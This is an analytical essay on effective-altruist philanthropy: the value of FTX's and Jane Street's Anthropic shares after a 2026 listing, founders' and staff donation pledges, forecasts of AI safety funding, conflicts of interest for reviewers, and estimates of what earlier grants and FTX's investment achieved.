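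The estate's court filings show that the Mubadala vehicle was the largest buyer, at about $500 million. Jane Street agreed to pay nearly $100 million. At $30 a share, that bought about 3.3 million shares, or 7.5% of the stake. After the split, that is 33 million shares, worth about $2.8 billion at $83 each. The firm's gain would be about $2.7 billion, less than a tenth of the gain implied by the headline.

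Even that figure assumes that Jane Street kept the shares, and there is no public evidence either way. A prospectus has to name only shareholders with more than 5% of a class of shares, and 33 million shares is far below that. Jane Street later bought other Anthropic shares in a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, which valued the company at $183 billion. Anthropic (2025) listed it among the significant investors but did not say how much each one invested. Money invested in that round had grown about eightfold at most by the listing, so the FTX shares gained much more value per dollar invested.

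Altruistic traders at Jane Street may benefit indirectly. A $2.7 billion gain split equally among the firm's roughly 2,600 employees would give each about $1 million, but the partners own the firm and would probably take most of it. Nobody has reported a donation from this profit. The Ford Foundation is the only charity among the buyers Grigera Naón names, so its shares are the part of FTX's stake most likely to fund grants.

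### Pledged, set aside and granted

Press reports often combine several promises into one total, though the sums may be at different stages of reaching charities. A pledge is only a stated intent to give. Shares that a donor has set aside are held in a fund or company meant for giving, and a working charity can use the money only once it receives a grant.

| Money | Value at $83 a share | Stage |
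|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $111 billion | Pledged, not legally binding |
| Shares pledged by staff | about $20 billion | Pledged |
| Anthropic's match on the staff's shares | about $46 billion | Promised under the company's scheme |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Set aside in a company that Anthropic owns |
| Donor-advised fund shares that Dario Amodei votes | $0.4 billion | Set aside in charitable accounts |
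| Gift for San Francisco Bay Area non-profits | $0.05 billion | Pledged through 2027, with the first $0.5 million granted |

The rows may overlap slightly, because the shares in donor-advised funds could have come from staff who took part in the matching scheme. The staff figures are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. Canelakes reports this estimate at $95 a share, which the table converts to $83.

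### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei's stated reason is that AI could produce "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). By the strict definition this is unlikely to be earning to give, because the founders say they started the company to influence how AI develops, which would make their wealth a by-product.

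The best-known estimate of the pledge, $37.8 billion, comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* It is based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026 and a guess by Forbes that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, which made each pledge worth roughly $5.4 billion.

The prospectus allows a better calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding from it, and after the offering these range from 237 million to 241 million shares, or 1.67 billion in all. The pledge is therefore worth

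0.8 × 1.67 billion × $83 ≈ $111 billion.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, gives $112 billion. Using the founders' shares from before the offering removes the small difference. Each founder actually held about 1.4% of the company in the summer, counting every share that options and similar rights could create. At that percentage, the February estimate would have been about $30 billion, although new shares issued after February explain part of the gap. The rest of the increase, from $30 billion to $111 billion, is due to the price. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private price, which works out at about $58 a share.

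Each $1 change in the share price now adds or removes $1.34 billion, as much as the estate received for all of FTX's shares. The founders can also easily abandon their pledge. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls their promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

The founders already have some cash from the offering, in which each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million before fees and tax. The total of almost $2 billion is slightly more than all the AI safety grants that funders expect to make in 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

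Founders of other companies often keep their shares because they would lose control by selling or donating them. Anthropic's founders will have much less reason to do so, because they jointly own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes. Each founder has an equal say in how to cast those votes. They can give away most of their ordinary shares and still run Anthropic.

### The staff scheme and the Public Benefit Fund

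About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation scheme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged stock worth $23 billion at $95 a share, which the company would match with $53 billion in shares. That average match of 2.3 to one implies that longer-serving employees pledged about two-thirds of the stock.

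The scheme is more generous for those people than anything a trader is likely to be offered. An early employee who gives $500,000 in shares directs $2 million to charity, as much as a trader who gives half of a $1 million salary for four years. The match also discourages employees from backing out, since those who keep their shares lose the company's contribution to causes they care about.

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund and says the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. According to TechCrunch, the baseline is the listing price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company, not a registered charity, which lets Anthropic switch between different forms of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the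 fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. It has not said when the fund will start to pay out.

Very little of the fund may go to AI safety. Anthropic has mentioned using it for large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to specific groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. The company says it does its safety research in-house, where the research also has commercial value.

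Anthropic estimates that it, its founders and its staff have promised a total of roughly 20% of its shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The figures in the table add up to about 18%.

### When the money can move

Most shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the prospectus date of 18 November 2026. That period ends on 17 May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results early enough. The founders have to wait up to 365 days, until November 2027, although they may be able to sell some shares after about 180. Current and former employees have had one earlier chance to sell, in February 2026, when Anthropic let them sell up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers.

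Much of the money will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. A donor makes an irrevocable gift to the account, usually for an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends grants from it. Dario Amodei has the right to vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares that such funds hold, worth about $384 million. Nobody can take those shares back, but American law sets no deadline for paying them out, so the charities that would use the money may wait as long for it as they would for a pledge.

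Grants from Anthropic itself are small so far. The company has pledged $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area non-profits. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research and action on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to placing early-career workers at non-profits to help those organisations use AI. Its gift closest to AI safety is $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but this counts as policy spending, not charity.

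### How much might reach AI safety

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has mentioned a similar figure, $40 billion. Both figures cover all causes.

A rough forecast of AI safety funding starts from the $177 billion that the founders, the staff and the match account for at $83 a share, excluding the Public Benefit Fund. The other inputs are guesses.

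| Case | Part of that value donors eventually give | Part that goes to AI safety | Years over which they give it | AI safety money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 5% | 20 | $0.1 billion |
| Middle | 50% | 15% | 15 | $0.9 billion |
| High | 90% | 30% | 10 | $4.8 billion |

The first input depends on the future share price and the donors' willingness to keep their word. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, is sceptical that they will, because she thinks utilitarians easily persuade themselves that a private luxury serves the general good. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they believe their own industry could bring either disaster or enormous benefits.

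AI safety may receive a large share of the donations because many of these donors have worried about the subject for years. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who now works at Anthropic. Dario Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed the 10% Pledge. Early in 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. But effective altruists also care about malaria and farmed animals, and people who already work on AI safety full-time may want to donate to other causes. The middle case assumes that 15% goes to AI safety, close to the 13.5% that respondents to the 2020 survey gave to long-term causes.

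Charities working on other causes are also preparing for the donations. GiveDirectly has secured investment to supply many more mobile phones, which recipients need for its cash transfers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks his contacts with the advisers who help such people plan their giving may matter more.

The high case is more than 40 times the low one, so the table is a poor basis for a budget. But even the low case is more than 30 times the $3 million a year that traders probably give to long-term causes.

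### Kaufman's argument for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, the former Google engineer who gave half his income for years, argued in December 2025 that if a great deal of money will reach your favourite charities next year, your own dollars do more good this year, while those charities still lack it. He especially favoured gifts that would help organisations get ready to use larger sums, because projects take time to grow. He was inclined to give more than usual himself.

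His reasoning can be tested on a trader who gives $500,000 a year to a research group. Other donors give the group $2 million this year and will give the same next year, unless Anthropic money raises that to $8 million. The trader could use savings to give both years' donations now.

| Trader's choice | Group's budget this year | Next year without new money | Next year with new money |
|---|---|---|---|
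| Give $500,000 each year | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Give $1 million now | $3 million | $2 million | $8 million |

Assume again that each doubling of a budget does the same amount of good, so that the good done in a year rises with the logarithm of the budget. Giving early then adds ln(3 ÷ 2.5) = 0.18 this year. Next year it costs ln(2.5 ÷ 2) = 0.22 if the new money fails to arrive, but only ln(8.5 ÷ 8) = 0.06 if it does. The net result is a loss of 0.04 or a gain of 0.12, so the trader should give early if the chance of new money is above

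0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.12) = 25%.

If the savings would otherwise have earned 5%, the threshold rises to 30%. A donor who gives early and is wrong about the new money loses little, so giving early is much safer than relying on FTX's promises was in 2022.

For a trader deciding now, the listing has made new money much more likely, and the lock-ups will keep most of it from arriving until at least spring. But larger donors have followed the same reasoning, and Moskovitz and Tuna are already giving faster because they expect others to follow. If that has raised the group's other income this year from $2 million to $6 million, giving early is still right when the new money comes, but the gain falls from 0.12 to about 0.013. The case for giving early is therefore strongest for small projects that the large funders haven't reached, and weakest for well-known organisations whose budgets have already grown.

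Groups that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support won't see their income rise next year, so a trader who likes their work has no reason to hurry and can go on giving steadily.

The same forecast affects the choice between donating and joining the field. If the money grows faster than the supply of people to hire, each donation adds fewer workers, so even a trader with a modest talent for the work may do more good by joining. A trader who expects the Anthropic donations has a reason both to give more this year and to look for a job in AI safety. Switching jobs is harder to reverse, so it makes sense to wait until grants, and not only pledges, have grown.

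### Donors who own the company under review

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. An organisation like METR, which tests what AI systems can do, could carry out these reviews. Karnofsky, who led the writing of the policy, has pointed out that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to potential reviewers.

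A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could then still depend on donors who have many. If Anthropic staff provided 40% of its budget, for example, a harsh report might both lower the share price and annoy those donors. The reviewer's managers would notice that risk even if nobody threatened them.

Critics also expect these donors to favour work that suits the company. Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI will receive little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer also has an interest here, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

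Karnofsky partly answers this in his remarks. He favours getting companies to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down, which he thinks they are more likely to do. If he is right, donors who fund this work rather than protest are choosing well, whatever shares they own. But critics see this as motivated reasoning, and outsiders can't tell whether the belief is sincere or merely convenient, since either would lead to the same grants.

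Donors can reduce the financial part of the conflict. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, and an employee could sell shares before making grants or let an independent fund choose the recipients. Selling reduces the conflict less for the founders, who will still control the company through their special share. It also doesn't address shared opinions. Most people who joined Anthropic believed that a safety-minded company should build powerful AI, and they will probably still believe it after they sell.

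New money may make the field less dependent on one couple, but it may not make the field's funders much more independent of Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's 2021 funding round, and Moskovitz and the foundation now called Macroscopic also invested. Gifts from traders can be useful because they come from outside this group, particularly to reviewers and to critics of the company. Traders at Jane Street are a partial exception, since their employer has also owned Anthropic shares.

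Some staff may also have felt pressure to pledge. Stock repeats a former employee's account of being asked in a job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the offer depended on his answer, but resigned before he received any shares. One man's memory shows little about the company's general practice. If the question was common, though, some staff may have pledged to get the job, and they may be the first to reconsider.

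### Who will choose the grants

Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

His organisation's experience suggests that more staff can solve much of the problem. Its technical AI safety team tripled in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought each dollar still did about as much good as before, though it was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced results. It had three grant investigators in late 2025, so each was responsible for about $47 million a year. At that rate, granting the $0.9 billion of the middle case would take only 19 more investigators.

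That rate is possible only with large grants to organisations that evaluators already know. Someone who makes 100 grants a year of $50,000 each moves $5 million, so spending $0.9 billion this way would take about 180 people, several times the number who do the work now. Without that many people, the new money will probably go to the organisations that are already best funded, or stay in donor-advised funds while donors look for advice.

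Advisers are competing for this business. Coefficient Giving says it has raised more than $300 million from outside donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing. Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help with AI safety. New donors who all use the same few advisers will add money but not many independent opinions. If one adviser turns a project down, the others may hear about it.

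## Estimates of what the donated money changed

The people who will grant the Anthropic money have little evidence of what earlier donations achieved. The available estimates measure only things that are easier to see than the effect on AI risk, such as how many people joined the field and how highly employers value them.

### How much money a good employee is worth

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire, if that person then did no work for three years. It published the answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The newest figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, in which 25 people at a meeting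 of leading community-building organisations answered different questions.

| Year | What the money would make up for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (median) | Losing a recent hire for three years | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2018 (median) | Losing a recent hire for three years | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024 (mean) | Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
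| 2024 (mean) | Leaving the post empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| 2024 (mean) | The movement never gaining such a person | $2 million | $7.3 million |

These estimates could justify either earning to give or direct work for a trader who gives away $500,000 a year. On the 2018 figures, three years of donations are worth more than three junior hires but only half as much as one senior hire. On the 2024 figures, one year's donation is worth more than the difference between the best and second-best candidates for a senior post, but it would take almost 15 years of donations to make up for the movement never gaining a senior person.

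Because the runner-up could have filled the job, the row that applies depends on what the runner-up does instead. If they find other useful work in the movement, the movement gains nearly a whole worker. Otherwise, it gains only the difference between what the two candidates would contribute.

80,000 Hours has very little confidence in its figures. Respondents answered quickly, and some had probably seen the previous year's results. They were valuing people their organisations had already chosen and trained, who are worth more than the next applicant. They also ignored what else donors could do with the money. One critic who pressed leaders on their answers found that they usually lowered the numbers or added caveats. The 2024 respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found these questions too hard.

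The high values also seem odd given the organisations' slow hiring and modest salaries. One trader who earns to give explains this by comparing good staff to clean water, which is worth thousands of dollars a year to him, though he would never pay that much because he can get it cheaply. Similarly, if an organisation could fill a post by paying more, an extra hire is worth no more to it in donations than the extra pay, which he thinks rarely exceeds the low six figures. An organisation that can't find the right person at any salary it could defend will sincerely give a much higher value.

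Estimates for AI safety researchers vary even more. Eighteen leaders said in 2018 how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% of answers ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. The later *Results of an Informal Survey on AI Grantmaking* gives a median of $125,000, from 50 blog readers with experience in the field. They were valuing an average graduate of a training programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, so some of the twentyfold gap reflects a difference in the researchers being valued.

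A commenter who knew the programme's finances said that even $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort, which suggests that training is cheap. Another commenter objected that the last person admitted is weaker than average, and that most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours preparing at somebody else's expense. The first replied that mentors look for different things, so an extra place doesn't simply go to the weakest applicant.

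### What drew people into the field

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy instead asked people whose careers it considered especially promising what had influenced them. Most were interested in protecting the long-term future. About 200 took part, and Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that the typical respondent spent three hours on the questions. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents gave about 40% of the credit for their largest influences to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion forums.

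In Open Philanthropy's survey, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and student groups were among the most influential, along with the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. LessWrong came slightly lower. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy's staff thought that a few efforts might have mattered more than a hundred times as much as the rest, but respondents spread the credit much more evenly. A donor who chose any well-known organisation on the list would therefore have done reasonably well. The survey provides little evidence about obscure organisations, since the staff chose which names to ask about.

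The survey probably overstates how much the money changed. Respondents were people whom the funder or its advisers already rated highly, and most of the influences they described date from 2015 to 2018. The survey leaves out people who tried the field and left, or whom the movement put off. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. For example, a student who credits 80,000 Hours might have found AI safety through a friend a year later. Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023, and *The case for AI safety capacity building work* uses both surveys to argue for funding such organisations.

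Influence can also do harm. A critic commenting on *EA meta funding landscape report* accepts that 80,000 Hours has had tremendous influence, but thinks it is probably more responsible than any other organisation for effective altruists working to make AI more capable. He also has friends who left promising careers in other causes because they were told they would do more good in AI safety. Donors who share his priorities would have reason to consider some of the survey's successes harmful.

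### Checks on individual grants

Few people have gone back to see what AI safety grants produced. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, spending about an hour and a half on each. He thought that six had gone better than expected and five as well as expected. Three had disappointed, three had failed, and he couldn't tell about the other six. The success rate was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six turned out.

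That is a respectable result for such early grants. But Sempere compared each project with what he would have expected of it, and that comparison doesn't show whether the grant was necessary or whether the work made AI safer. A researcher who published everything they promised might have done the same on a university salary without the grant.

Training programmes have better records because they can track what their participants do afterwards. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), MATS reports that 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Other programmes probably do worse, and a job in "AI safety" may be at a company that is also racing to build more powerful systems. *Survey of AI safety* includes a remark that most fellowships are internship programmes for the laboratories.

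The value of another trainee has also changed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, many from programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce, so money that trains one more beginner now adds to the number of people waiting for mentors, whereas in 2018 it added to a tiny field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a similar problem in hiring, with some jobs drawing hundreds of applicants but only a few whom employers want.

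### Why small early gifts may have counted for more

Salaried traders gave much less than Moskovitz or FTX, but some of them gave much earlier. The whole field spent $3.3 million in 2015, and recorded grants for 2025 were about 170 times that. If each doubling of money does the same amount of good, a dollar in 2015 did about 170 times as much good as a dollar in 2025.

That ratio is almost certainly too high. At the end of 2016 only about 20 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, by one very rough count, and there were few others to hire. The leaders' own preferences imply a much smaller ratio. In 2017 the median organisation valued $100 immediately as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, a dollar given now is worth as much as 1.14¹⁰, or about 3.7, dollars given ten years later. But a trader who invested the money at 7% would have about twice as much to give after ten years,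 so giving early would be a little under twice as valuable as investing first.

80,000 Hours is one organisation on which to test this, since Gordon-Brown and his wife, as he remembers it, supplied over 15% of its budget in 2014. In 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, the median leader thought that doubling their organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good. If the good done grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is

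ln 1.28 ÷ ln 2 = 0.36,

and losing 15% of the budget costs 1 − 0.85^0.36, or about 6% of the good. Organisations were poorer in 2014 than in 2017, so the true loss may have been larger. Six per cent of one year's work at an organisation that ranked near the top of Open Philanthropy's survey is a great deal for one household to pay for. On the other hand, another donor might have covered part of the gap.

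The Centre for Effective Altruism had even less money. It offered its first staff £15,000 a year, so the £7,000 that MacAskill lent it would have paid one of them for about five and a half months. One of its first major donations was $10,000 from Julia Wise, then a prison social worker. A few thousand pounds could then decide whether somebody stayed in the job, but a $10,000 gift could not do that for either organisation now.

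MIRI spent roughly $1 million in 2014, much of it from individual donors, when it was one of the few groups working on AI risk. In 2020 it said that the research it had begun in 2017 had progressed more slowly than it had hoped. Its early donors got much less mathematics for their money than they expected. But Yudkowsky worked there, and his writing is among the strongest influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, so the donors may have funded something valuable other than the research they meant to support.

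These examples are biased towards survivors, as are the traders' own accounts. A fair test would include every small group that a trader funded in 2014 and that had closed by 2016, but nobody has published such a list.

### What the Future Fund's $32 million added

To estimate what the Future Fund's AI grants added, let *r* be the proportion that grantees returned to the bankruptcy estate, and *d* the proportion of the rest that other funders would have paid anyway or later replaced. The addition is then

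$32 million × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*).

Neither number is public. The $1.25 million that the Alignment Research Center returned and the $6.5 million that the estate asked about at the Center for AI Safety make up at most 24% of the total. Most of the other AI grants were small, but the estate recovered enough across all causes that 10% to 60% is a plausible range for *r*.

The Alignment Research Center also has a high *d*, since other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Projects that regrantors found probably have a lower *d*, because the large funders often didn't know about them. The table shows the money added for AI safety, in millions of dollars.

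| | Others would have paid 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grantees returned 10%** | 20.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| **30%** | 15.7 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| **60%** | 9.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

The middle estimate is $11.2 million, about a third of the headline figure. Raising *d* by ten percentage points lowers the estimate by $2.2 million, and raising *r* by the same amount lowers it by $1.6 million, so it depends slightly more on what other funders would have done than on what the estate recovered.

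A grant that another funder would have made a year later still has some value, because the work starts sooner. At the median leader's 2018 discount rate of 16%, a year's head start is worth about 14% of the grant.

It may also be wrong to subtract *d* at all, because when FTX paid for something that Tallinn would have funded, Tallinn kept his money and could fund something else. If other funders spent everything they saved on equally good AI safety projects, the field gained the full $22.4 million that grantees kept in the middle case. Open Philanthropy had more money than its few grantmakers could give away, so its savings may have sat unused for years, but smaller funders probably spent theirs.

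The $11.2 million is worth about 90 researchers at $125,000 each, but only four or five at the figure of $2.5 million each that leaders gave in 2018.

### The costs

In the middle case, AI safety grantees kept $22.4 million that would otherwise have gone to FTX's creditors, many of whom never got back the full value of their cryptocurrency. That is twice what the field gained. People who think it wrong to pay for good works with stolen deposits won't accept any calculation in which the grants offset the theft.

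Anyone estimating the net effect has to decide how much of the fraud to attribute to the giving. The grants themselves were a tiny part of the fraud, but Bankman-Fried's reputation for generosity made customers, lenders and journalists trust him more. If that reputation was responsible for only 1% of the roughly $8 billion that customers lost, it caused $80 million in losses, seven times the middle estimate of the gain.

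The grantees had costs too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of them each spent $50,000 on lawyers, and that 50 people each lost six months of work when promised money failed to arrive. The legal bills would come to $2.5 million, and the lost time, at $250,000 for a year of work, to $6.25 million. Together they would cancel more than three-quarters of the $11.2 million.

The effect of lost trust is harder to estimate. When Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists after the collapse, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Some of them may have stopped giving or applying for jobs. The survey did not cover outsiders who might otherwise have joined.

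Earning to give also has a drawback unrelated to FTX, because a person who trades isn't doing research. The surveys suggest that about 100 traders belonged to the movement. If one in ten would otherwise have worked on AI safety, the field lost ten people. That is about 3% of the 300 or so technical researchers it had in 2022, but it would have been half of the field in 2016. Meanwhile, traders gave perhaps $3 million a year to long-term causes, enough to pay 12 people at $250,000 each. On these figures the gain and loss are nearly equal, so the net effect depends on whether the missing ten would have been unusually good researchers, as people who can get a job at Jane Street might well have been.

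### Did FTX's investment speed up AI?

FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic was about 16 times as large as its grants to AI safety. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and announced another $580 million in April 2022, in a round that Bankman-Fried led. The FTX group had therefore supplied around 70% of the money Anthropic had raised by then. The shares carried no votes, so any effect came from what the money paid for.

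Critics argue that the $500 million increased the risk by letting Anthropic, a company of modest size, pay for the enormous amounts of computing needed to compete with OpenAI and Google. Each additional competitor gives the others a reason to release systems sooner and test them less. Anthropic released its first chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Critics can make this argument without doubting the founders' sincerity, because competition speeds up development whatever the companies intend.

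Defenders reply that the race was already under way, and that it is better to have a cautious company near the front. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. It has published influential research on interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. In September 2023 it adopted a policy of tightening its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, though government pressure might have led them to do so anyway. The dispute is largely about whether rivals copied Anthropic's caution more than they hurried because of its products, and no one can observe what would have happened without the company.

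Both sides' arguments depend on FTX's investment in Anthropic having made a difference, but other investors might have supplied the money. Google invested about $300 million in early 2023, and Anthropic raised another $450 million that May. If those investors would have invested anyway, FTX brought Anthropic's growth forward by about a year at most. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, far more than FTX had.

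This argument reduces the harm and the benefit equally, so it can't show which was larger. The investment also remains important even if others would have provided 80% of the $500 million, because the remaining $100 million is nine times the middle estimate of what the Future Fund's grants added. Someone who thinks Anthropic has been even slightly bad for safety per dollar could reasonably conclude that Bankman-Fried's money did the cause more harm than good, while someone who thinks it has been slightly good should credit the investment with most of the benefit.

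Others might not have stepped in so easily, for two reasons. First, apart from Bankman-Fried, nearly all the investors Anthropic named in the 2022 round were his colleagues or funders from the effective altruism movement, including Ellison, Singh, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The company may have preferred investors who shared its concerns, but it may also have had few other offers for a business with no product. Second, when Google and the others invested in 2023, Anthropic could show them a model it had built largely with FTX's money.
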